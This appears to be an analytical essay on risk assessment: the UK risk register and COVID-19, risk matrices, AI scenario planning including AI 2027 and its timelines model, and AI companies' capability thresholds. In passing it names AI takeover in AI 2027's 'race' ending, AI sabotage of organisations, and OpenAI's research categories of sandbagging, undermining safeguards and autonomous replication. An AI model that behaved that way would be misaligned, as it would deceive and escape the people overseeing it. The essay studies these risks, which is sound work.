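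4. **Probabilities.** Analysts think there is a 2% chance that such a plot is under way. If it is, they give the FBI a 30% chance of finding a trainee by the deadline. If it is not, they allow a 3% chance that the FBI will find one anyway.

The forecast for the question is then:

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 3.5%

If the FBI does find a trainee, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a plot:

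(0.02 × 0.30) / 0.035 ≈ 17%

If the deadline passes and the FBI finds no one, the probability falls only to about 1.5%.

A rise from 2% to 17% in the probability of a plot could justify warning aircrews and looking for other trainees. The size of that rise depends heavily on the 3% chance of finding such a trainee when there is no plot. If innocent explanations were common enough to make that chance 15%, finding a trainee would raise the probability of a plot only to about 4%. The FBI could check the 3% against how often flight schools had reported suspicious students in the past, but it would have had no such record for the 2%.

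The main benefit is deciding in advance what a piece of news would mean. In late August 2001, the CIA's director received a briefing on Moussaoui's arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". According to the 9/11 Commission, the news had no effect on warning because nobody had set up the system to recognize its importance.

Several organizations have put versions of the proposal into practice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version on its forecasting site, Foretell. According to CSET's *Future Indices*, staff chose measurable trends that bear on a broad scenario, such as growing tension between the United States and China, and combined the crowd's forecasts of them. This shows that the method is practical, but it does not show that the method gives better warnings.

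The tournament showed that people can forecast short-range political events well, which supports one part of the proposal. It did not show whether anyone can pick the short-range questions that matter for a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change those people's views of the risk from AI. They then estimated how much information each question would provide about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. These estimates can help a team decide which questions to ask first, but they depend on how far forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether those changes would make their forecasts for 2100 more accurate.

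## The UK risk register and the COVID-19 pandemic

The British government ties its descriptions of risk to ranges of odds, which Sherman Kent gave up trying to get his colleagues to do. It has assessed floods, terrorist attacks, epidemics and dozens of other emergencies in a classified national risk assessment since 2005 and in a public National Risk Register since 2008. Until COVID-19, officials consistently rated pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. They had planned only for small outbreaks of diseases other than flu, but the 2020 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

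### One scenario and two scores

For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that its experts consider plausible. In guidance for the 2019 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explained that using these scenarios keeps them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, which covers deaths, economic damage, disruption to services and other harms. The two scores determine the scenario's position on a grid called a risk matrix.

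The register is a list of threats with rough estimates, a method that Touzet and colleagues call semi-quantitative. The likelihood bands in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The register excludes very unlikely scenarios. In the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), the last public edition before COVID-19, accidents and natural hazards needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years to be included.

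The classified flu assessment from 2019, which the Inquiry released as *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), shows where the numbers came from. Officials assumed that half of the UK's 65.6 million people would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die:

65,600,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 820,000 deaths

They counted four flu pandemics in the past 100 years, one of them about as deadly as the scenario, and put the chance of another like it at 1–2% a year. They based the score on the main scenario but also described variations, including a virus that killed 10% of those who fell ill (3.28 million deaths) and a milder pandemic with a 2% annual chance.

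### The ratings before 2020

Besides flu, the classified assessments had one other scenario for human infectious disease outbreaks, an "emerging infectious disease". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, compares the two scenarios. In every edition of the assessments, half the population fell ill in the flu scenario.

| Edition | Flu: deaths | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: people ill |
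|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2014, pandemic flu scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, according to *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), another document from the Inquiry. An emerging infectious disease scored 3 for both, according to the companion assessment, *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024). The flu scores were the same in 2016. In 2019, flu's likelihood score fell to 3, but only because officials had switched to a shorter time period. In the 2017 public register, the Cabinet Office expected an emerging disease to cause up to 100 deaths and called it less likely than a flu pandemic.

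The Department of Health had based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002–2003 and spread mainly among close contacts and in hospitals. As a result, no scenario covered a disease other than flu that killed more than 1,000 people in the UK, where COVID-19 went on to kill more than 200,000.

### What the Inquiry found

The Inquiry called this gap a fundamental error. It accepted that flu was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, but rejected several witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already shown that such diseases could emerge. A government assessment of emerging diseases, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), even noted that an airborne one could keep spreading from person to person.

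Its second main criticism was that officials planned to cope with a pandemic instead of preventing one. They left countermeasures out of the flu scenario because their effects would depend on the virus, and treated the resulting deaths as more or less inevitable. In the emerging disease scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak. Neither scenario combined a huge outbreak with contact tracing, so officials never asked what tracing on that scale would require.

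The Inquiry also found that officials had given too little thought to how one emergency can cause another, how poor health and poverty make people vulnerable, and what the country could do in a crisis. For example, nobody had assessed the risks of a lockdown, and restrictions contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. From 2008 to 2019, the assessments referred to a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed.

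Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible unit, defended the single scenarios. She told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios. The system relied on capabilities that the government could quickly adapt. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) describes how officials look for consequences that many risks share. In its example, an industrial accident causes 200 casualties, a terrorist attack 400 and a flood 1,000, so hospitals should prepare for 1,000 whatever the cause. This is a sensible way to prepare for unlisted threats, but it works less well for prevention, because measures that stop a virus from spreading don't prevent floods.

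The Inquiry recommended replacing the single scenario with a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, an approach closer to scenario planning. It also recommended that risk assessments cover prevention, combinations of emergencies and the country's actual capabilities, and give less weight to likelihood.

### What a risk matrix can get wrong

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes a weakness that risk matrices would have even if every scenario were well chosen. An invented example has two risks on a matrix with likelihood bands of 1–5% and 5–25%, and impact bands of 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 deaths.

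| Risk | Probability | Deaths | Likelihood band | Impact band | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 4.9% | 9,000 | 1–5% | 1,000–10,000 | 441 |
| Heatwave | 5.1% | 1,100 | 5–25% | 1,000–10,000 | 56 |

Both risks are in the same impact band, but the heatwave is one likelihood band higher, so it ranks above the dam failure. Yet the expected deaths from the dam failure are about eight times as high. Such mistakes are possible because each cell of the matrix covers a wide range of expected deaths. The heatwave's cell runs from 50 (5% of 1,000) to 2,500 (25% of 10,000), and the dam failure's runs from 10 to 500.

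Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the deadlier risks are the less likely ones, as is common with disasters. Suppose one risk has a 3% chance of killing 9,000 people and another has a 4% chance of killing 8,000, which gives 270 and 320 expected deaths. Two other risks have a 6% chance of killing 2,000 and a 10% chance of killing 1,200, which gives 120 expected deaths each. The matrix ranks both risks with 120 expected deaths above both of the larger ones, so all four comparisons are wrong, while tossing a coin would get about two right.

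The top and bottom bands are even less informative because they have no outer limit. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses similar scales in its register, *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), where the highest band for deaths starts at 5,001. An outbreak that killed 8,200 people would get the same score for deaths as a pandemic that killed 820,000. The lowest likelihood band, "below 0.2%", covers both a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in a million. Many of the AI catastrophes that worry people would be in one or both of these bands.

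Probability bands let assessors give an estimate without claiming more precision than they have. Many experts could agree that the chance of a severe flu pandemic within five years is 5–25%, but nobody could defend a figure of 7.3%. The Cabinet Office says in its *Risk assessment methodology* that a shared scale also allows like-for-like comparison of attacks with accidents and natural hazards. The comparison is not fully like-for-like, however, because officials now assess attacks over two years and everything else over five. At a constant rate, a 12% chance over two years is a 27% chance over five, which would move an attack up a band.

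A range such as 4–10% would convey the uncertainty just as honestly, without a boundary at 5% that changes the ranking. UKHSA partly conveys this uncertainty with arrows on its matrix that show how many bands a score might be wrong by. Bands are precise enough for deciding which risks need a national plan, since those risks often differ by factors of thousands, but too coarse for deciding which of two serious risks should get the next million pounds. In 2019 the Cabinet Office warned against basing strategy only on a risk's position on the matrix.

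### Scenario, probability or use

Replacing the risk register's bands with exact numbers would not have prevented the failure over COVID-19, because a scenario with 750,000 deaths would still have ranked far above one with 200.

The probabilities were also imperfect. In 2018 the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, was briefed that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of happening each year and could kill 750,000 people in the worst case. The 3% came from all three flu pandemics of the twentieth century, but only one had been about as lethal as the worst case. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the briefing combined the probability of one scenario with the damage from another. Multiplying them gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, three times as many as the 1% chance implied by one such pandemic in a century. This mistake exaggerated the danger of a pandemic, so it can't explain why the country was unprepared.

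The assessments included no probability for a coronavirus pandemic. Even a very cautious estimate would have been high enough to include one in the register. Dangerous new coronaviruses had been appearing about once a decade, with SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. If each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic within five years would be about 0.05%, ten times the minimum for the 2017 register. This weakens the Inquiry's argument for giving likelihood less weight. Officials may have dismissed the possibility as implausible, but they did so without an estimate that anyone could challenge.

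So the choice of scenario was a failure, and officials had noticed the same kind of problem with other risks. In the 2019 assessment, they admitted that a single scenario can "mask cumulative risk". Their example was animal disease, where one particular outbreak may be unlikely even though an outbreak of some kind is much more likely.

Adding a coronavirus scenario might not have been enough. Flu had topped the list for about 15 years, and the country was still not well prepared for it. The government never updated its 2011 pandemic strategy. Its chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment unevenly when making decisions about prevention. He raised the matter twice more the following year and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". A coronavirus scenario in the same style might have produced another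 plan for staff absences and burials. But officials already expected to trace contacts in small outbreaks, so a scenario with a large outbreak might have made them ask how many tracers they would need.

Officials also lacked an estimate of how much each measure would reduce the risk, except in one case. In a variation on the flu scenario, they calculated that treating patients with antiviral drugs would cut deaths by 60%, from 820,000 to 328,000. The government had a stockpile of those drugs. A similar estimate for testing, tracing and quarantine would have been very uncertain, but it would have given officials a reason to compare the cost of preparing these measures with the lives they might save.

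### Changes since the pandemic, and the place of AI

A document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that officials rewrote the pandemic scenario in 2022 to cover more than a single disease. They also raised the likelihood ratings of both disease scenarios and the impact rating of the emerging one. In the 2026 register, a pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance within five years. The scenario now allows for an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", but up to half the population still falls ill, as in the flu scenario.

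*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, and that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. But each risk still has a single reasonable worst-case scenario and a single lead department, although the Inquiry wanted to abolish the lead-department system for emergencies as wide-ranging as a pandemic.

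UKHSA has gone further and written separate scenarios for flu and coronavirus pandemics. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency puts the chance of one or the other above 25%. This could be consistent with the national figure, because two independent risks of 15% each would give a combined chance of 28%. The two registers differ more clearly on disease X, which the national register scores but UKHSA does not, because it considers its own method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. UKHSA expects a new disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, and the planners of 2019 relied on much the same expectation.

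AI first appeared in the register in 2023. According to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, officials warned at the time of misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. They now class AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assess it by a different method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) includes AI among 26 such risks. Departments must also show how AI could make sudden emergencies worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

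The July 2026 edition has seven new risks (Defence Online, 2026). They include a cyberattack on water infrastructure and interference in democracy, but none is a failure of AI itself. In February, the MP Iqbal Mohamed had asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them, but replied that the science department has its own AI risk register, which does (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

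The separate register means somebody in government is considering the threat. But a chronic risk has no position on the national matrix, so ministers can't use the matrix to compare AI with floods or pandemics. An AI disaster that unfolded within days would be a sudden emergency, and unless a department writes a scenario for it, it could be overlooked as a coronavirus pandemic was. That pandemic was too large for one scenario and was not the flu described in the other.

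## Scenarios of AI development

The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted British officials to replace their single pandemic scenario with several. Convergence Analysis had made a similar proposal for AI in February 2024, in an essay by Corin Katzke. He argues that neither AI experts nor forecasters can reliably predict how AI will develop, so people who work on AI policy should test each strategy against several plausible futures.

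Later evidence supports his doubts about forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. But planners can correct for an error that mostly goes in one direction more easily than for random error, by giving more weight to fast progress for as long as the pattern lasts.

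Katzke wants scenarios to complement forecasts. A perfect strategy would work in every future, but most work in only some, so anyone choosing a strategy has to judge which futures are more likely. Writing the scenarios first shows which forecasts would be useful.

### How parameters become scenarios

Katzke builds scenarios from "strategic parameters", uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best. One is the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The economist Anton Korinek considered three values: about five years, about 20 years, and business as usual. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios.

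The combinations matter because the implications of one parameter can depend on another. For example, if safety turns out to be easy, reaching AGI in five years might be better than reaching it in 20, since the benefits would arrive sooner, even though many people would rather have the extra time to prepare.

The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would cope with advanced AI, used four parameters with three values each and one with six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 scenarios. Instead of examining all of these, they examined each parameter separately, so they could not see most of the interactions between parameters. Course notes from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, give the example of ten parameters with five values each, or 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios, which would take one person more than 18 years of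 nonstop work at one minute per scenario.

Staff at the think tank CFG listed 25 parameters, kept nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 2⁹ = 512 possible scenarios. They then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. For example, they ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China unless AI had first sped up AI research, which removes a quarter of the combinations. The final five scenarios, published in CFG's *The future of AI*, range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. CFG intends policymakers to check their policies against all five.

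The five scenarios don't show which futures are likely. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, saying this was because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are improbable. It also removed futures with a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. By CFG's definitions, the removed futures include one in which a Chinese developer is more than a year ahead of everyone else, so a policy could work in all five scenarios and still fail in that one.

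### Plans that do tolerably well in every future

Robust decision making is a way to choose a plan when people cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to fix the worst failures and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all the futures, even if a different plan would do better in any particular one.

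One measure of "tolerably well" is regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved in that future. The minimax-regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the invented example below, a funder has one budget and three plans, and the scores measure how much harm each plan prevents. The last column assumes a 60% chance of slow progress, 30% of medium and 10% of fast.

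| Plan | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train new researchers | 100 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 75 |
| Secure today's models | 20 | 40 | 90 | 80 | 33 |
| Split the budget | 70 | 55 | 50 | 40 | 63.5 |

Training researchers has the highest expected value, but if progress is fast, they finish training too late to prevent 90 units of harm that another choice would have prevented. Minimax regret therefore favours splitting the budget, although on the funder's own probabilities this is expected to prevent 11.5 fewer units of harm than training researchers.

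Which plan has the highest expected value depends on the probabilities. If the funder thinks the chance of fast progress is 50% and of slow progress 20%, securing today's models has the highest expected value, at 61, compared with 55.5 for the split. But if medium progress stays at 30%, the split has the highest expected value whenever the chance of slow progress is between about 26% and 46%. Experts whose estimates all fall in that range can agree on a plan without agreeing on the exact probabilities.

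Adding a plan that nobody chooses can change how minimax regret ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that bets everything on fast progress, preventing 150 units of harm if progress is fast and none otherwise. The split's largest regret rises from 40 to 100, while that of securing today's models stays at 80. The rule now ranks securing today's models above the split, although neither plan has changed and the new plan is not chosen.

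Analysts also have to judge probabilities when they choose which futures to put in the table. The rule gives every future in the table full weight, even one with a one-in-a-million chance, so they have to decide which futures are too unlikely to include.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of AI development, follows a single future in detail. AI takes over the coding and then the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The story then has two possible endings, a "race" in which AI wipes out humanity and a "slowdown" in which people survive.

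Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced AI 2027. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. They also hoped that a full picture would reveal questions they had missed, and that concrete claims would let people judge later who had been right.

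*AI 2027* was updated in November 2025 with a note clarifying its timelines. When the scenario was published, its team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance) were somewhat later because the remaining probability was spread over many later years. Readers can easily miss this because a story has to happen on particular dates. Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to futures they had imagined in detail, and readers of *AI 2027* could easily do the same.

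### The model behind the dates

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method extends a trend in "time horizons", which the research group METR measures. A model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The 80% time horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months.

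Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings. At a steady pace that is 73 months, which means spring 2031. But he gave a 45% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This comes to 37 months, or spring 2028. (The full model adds other adjustments, including for AI that speeds up AI research.)

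The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about this curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*. However large *n* is, the formula never gives more than 45 months, so time horizons become infinite by the end of 2028 whatever their starting length. If the AI of March 2025 could have managed only one-second tasks, the superhuman coder would have arrived about five months later under this curve, compared with 44 months later under steady doubling. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on how capable AI was at the outset. *The practical value of flawed models* replies to the critique, but its author had also found the curve suspicious and had set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

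The second method starts from the date when AI masters a set of AI research tasks and adds time for each ability still missing. One item covers unknown obstacles, much like Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category. At the pace of progress in 2024, Lifland allowed 5.5 months for it, Jurkovic three, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch almost 15. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters endorsed the method and called 2027 conceivable, but their inputs gave a median of 2032. Lifland's inputs gave 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027.

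*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* discusses the model, its presentation, and what kinds of futurism are useful. The modellers have also revised the model more than once. In May 2025, after earlier feedback, Lifland moved his median from each method back by two years. In December they disclosed a coding mistake that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, shifting the model's median by about nine months. They also added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but a weaker defence of presenting it through simulations and graphs, because these make intuitive judgements look like measurements.

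### How the predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including the prediction that companies would advertise early AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them.

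The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on a widely used coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. The team graded its own predictions, though it published all of them with their results. These early predictions provide little evidence about the most important part of the scenario, which is what happens once AI can do AI research.

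The team's expectations have changed several times since. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when coding would be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the team was looking for alternatives to time horizons because nobody knew what time horizon would count as full automation, or whether any finite horizon would (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

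A larger change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

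This supports Katzke's argument more than it supports any particular forecast. A planner who had prepared only for the late-2029 median would have had to start again within a year, while one who had also tested plans against a fast scenario would have had a plan ready. The fast scenario may still be wrong, because the estimate behind the November revision is uncertain.

### What a six-week delay achieves

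The group has also moved from making predictions to giving advice. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group can now use its model to help judge smaller measures too.

On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's head, calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

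*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, uses the group's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, according to the group's model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as a legal requirement, would delay it by about two months.

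The same model's predictions had been badly wrong only weeks earlier, so the figure of two to three days deserves little trust by itself. The ranking of the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait is more reliable, because it would reverse only if the model were wrong about one relative to the other by a factor of about five or more. Still, the ranking compares a single delay with a rule that applies to every new model.

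The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). If six weeks of work made theft much harder, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Judging that would require estimating how much risk the work removes.

### The AI Pathways workshop

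Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, combined scenarios with probabilities from the start. In 2023 they held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists, who wanted to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030 based on two uncertainties. The first was how fast AI would take off and whether one developer or many would lead. The second was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top 20 or so developments, the group identified US government policies or agreements between AI companies that could make a difference, and turned these into forecasting questions.

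The median forecast probabilities that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 were 51% and 68%, presumably with and without policies on AI hardware. A developer counted as at the forefront if its training run used at least a tenth of the computing power that trained the first transformative AI.

How much safer the policies would make the world depends equally on the workshop's difference of 17 percentage points and on how much having more than ten such developers raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% with more than ten and 4% with fewer. The policies would then reduce it by 0.17 × 1 percentage point, or about one in 600. If having more than ten developers raised the risk by five points instead of one, the benefit would be five times as large.

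On average, only five or six people answered each question, so a median could move noticeably if one person changed their mind. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The forecasts are better for suggesting which policies to examine more closely than for ranking policies whose forecasts differ by a few points.

One group also wrote a story describing how a lasting pause in AI development might come about. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which is close to what happened. Terrorists then use a similar model to blackmail politicians, and the outcry leads to a treaty. But in the story China stays at least five years behind, while Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anyone who favors the treaty would need to test the idea again with China close behind.

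### Biases in fictional scenarios

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that planners who leave out probabilities can still be biased. People can fixate on one scenario and judge everything else by it. Extra detail makes a story seem more likely, and frightening stories draw attention away from ordinary ones. For instance, Montgomery and Nelson complain that the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips distracts from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

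Defending against a vivid but unlikely threat can waste money and also make another threat worse. The best example comes from nuclear planning. In 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

Montgomery and Nelson want to keep using scenarios, since people who estimate probabilities often round small ones down to zero. They praise a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals could not handle a surge of patients. That lesson would hold for many epidemics, however unlikely the attack. They recommend using several scenarios, including dull ones, and changing as little about the world as possible. For example, they advise against assuming machine learning methods that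 do not exist yet.

The last piece of advice has proved poor, because a writer who followed it in 2020 could hardly have described the AI of 2026. Kokotajlo was bolder in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw models that reason step by step, sweeping American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Bold predictions can also fail. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90% chance to human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later called the prediction "complete gibberish".

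The warning about fixating on one scenario is still sound, and it applies more to *AI 2027* than to CFG's five scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This would help only if people also read the alternatives.

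## Hazard analysis and capability thresholds at AI companies

*AI 2027* follows one possible future over several years. AI companies make a narrower decision every few months about what protections a new model needs before anyone uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to make this decision. They list threats, decide what a model would have to be able to do before each threat became serious, and add safeguards once a model can do it. This method doesn't require them to estimate how likely the harm is. American reactor designers worked in much the same way before 1975, using a fixed list of accidents.

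### From a listed threat to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. The first concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist, and works like this:

1. Anthropic describes the threat. Someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses a model to make and deploy a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
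2. It identifies the ability that the scenario depends on, which is giving such a person significant help.
3. It tests its models for that ability.
4. Models that may have the ability get a set of protections, including filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft.

Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its new model had the ability, though it had not shown that the model had it. Such a rule still implies a probability above which the protections are worthwhile. Suppose, hypothetically, that they cost $10 million and would prevent $5 billion in expected damage if the model has the ability. They are then worth buying if the chance that it has the ability is above 0.2%.

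The other three thresholds cover new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and AI that can automate research. For these, Anthropic no longer fixes a list of controls in advance. It expects a developer to make "a strong argument" that its models are safe enough. For biological weapons, the developer must show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard compares two probabilities without giving a number for either. A rise in the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 doubles it, while a rise from 1% to 1.5% increases it by only half but is 50 times as large in absolute terms. People could reasonably disagree about which increase is significant.

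Crossing a threshold also has less drastic consequences than it once did. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations if other companies did not. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong protections and it does not.

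### Which threats get a threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained how it chooses which threats to focus on. It looks for a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood, and for a clear way in which AI adds to the danger. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be much warning of a threat.

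Anthropic does consider probability when it chooses which threats to list. In a footnote, it says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and at other times reasons informally. It says it keeps the list short because studying many more threats would spread its staff too thin. This is a good reason to leave some threats out, though it would be more convincing if Anthropic published the rough estimates. Comparing threats with past events helps guard against vivid but far-fetched stories, but it can also mislead, as it did when British officials expected the next coronavirus to behave like SARS.

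OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists OpenAI's five criteria for a threat, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A threat must meet all five, according to The Decoder. Threats that could be severe but do not yet meet the criteria go into "research categories", for which OpenAI is developing scenarios and tests. These threats include sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and continuing to run without human help).

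"Measurable" differs from the other four tests because a threat can be just as dangerous when nobody has a way to measure it, although without a measurement a company can't tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Touzet and colleagues argue that, across the field, what developers measure depends more on which measurements are available than on which scenarios matter most. OpenAI's research categories partly address this problem, because they at least keep unmeasured threats on a written list. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI also promised to search continually for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, which would have meant some work on the catch-all category.

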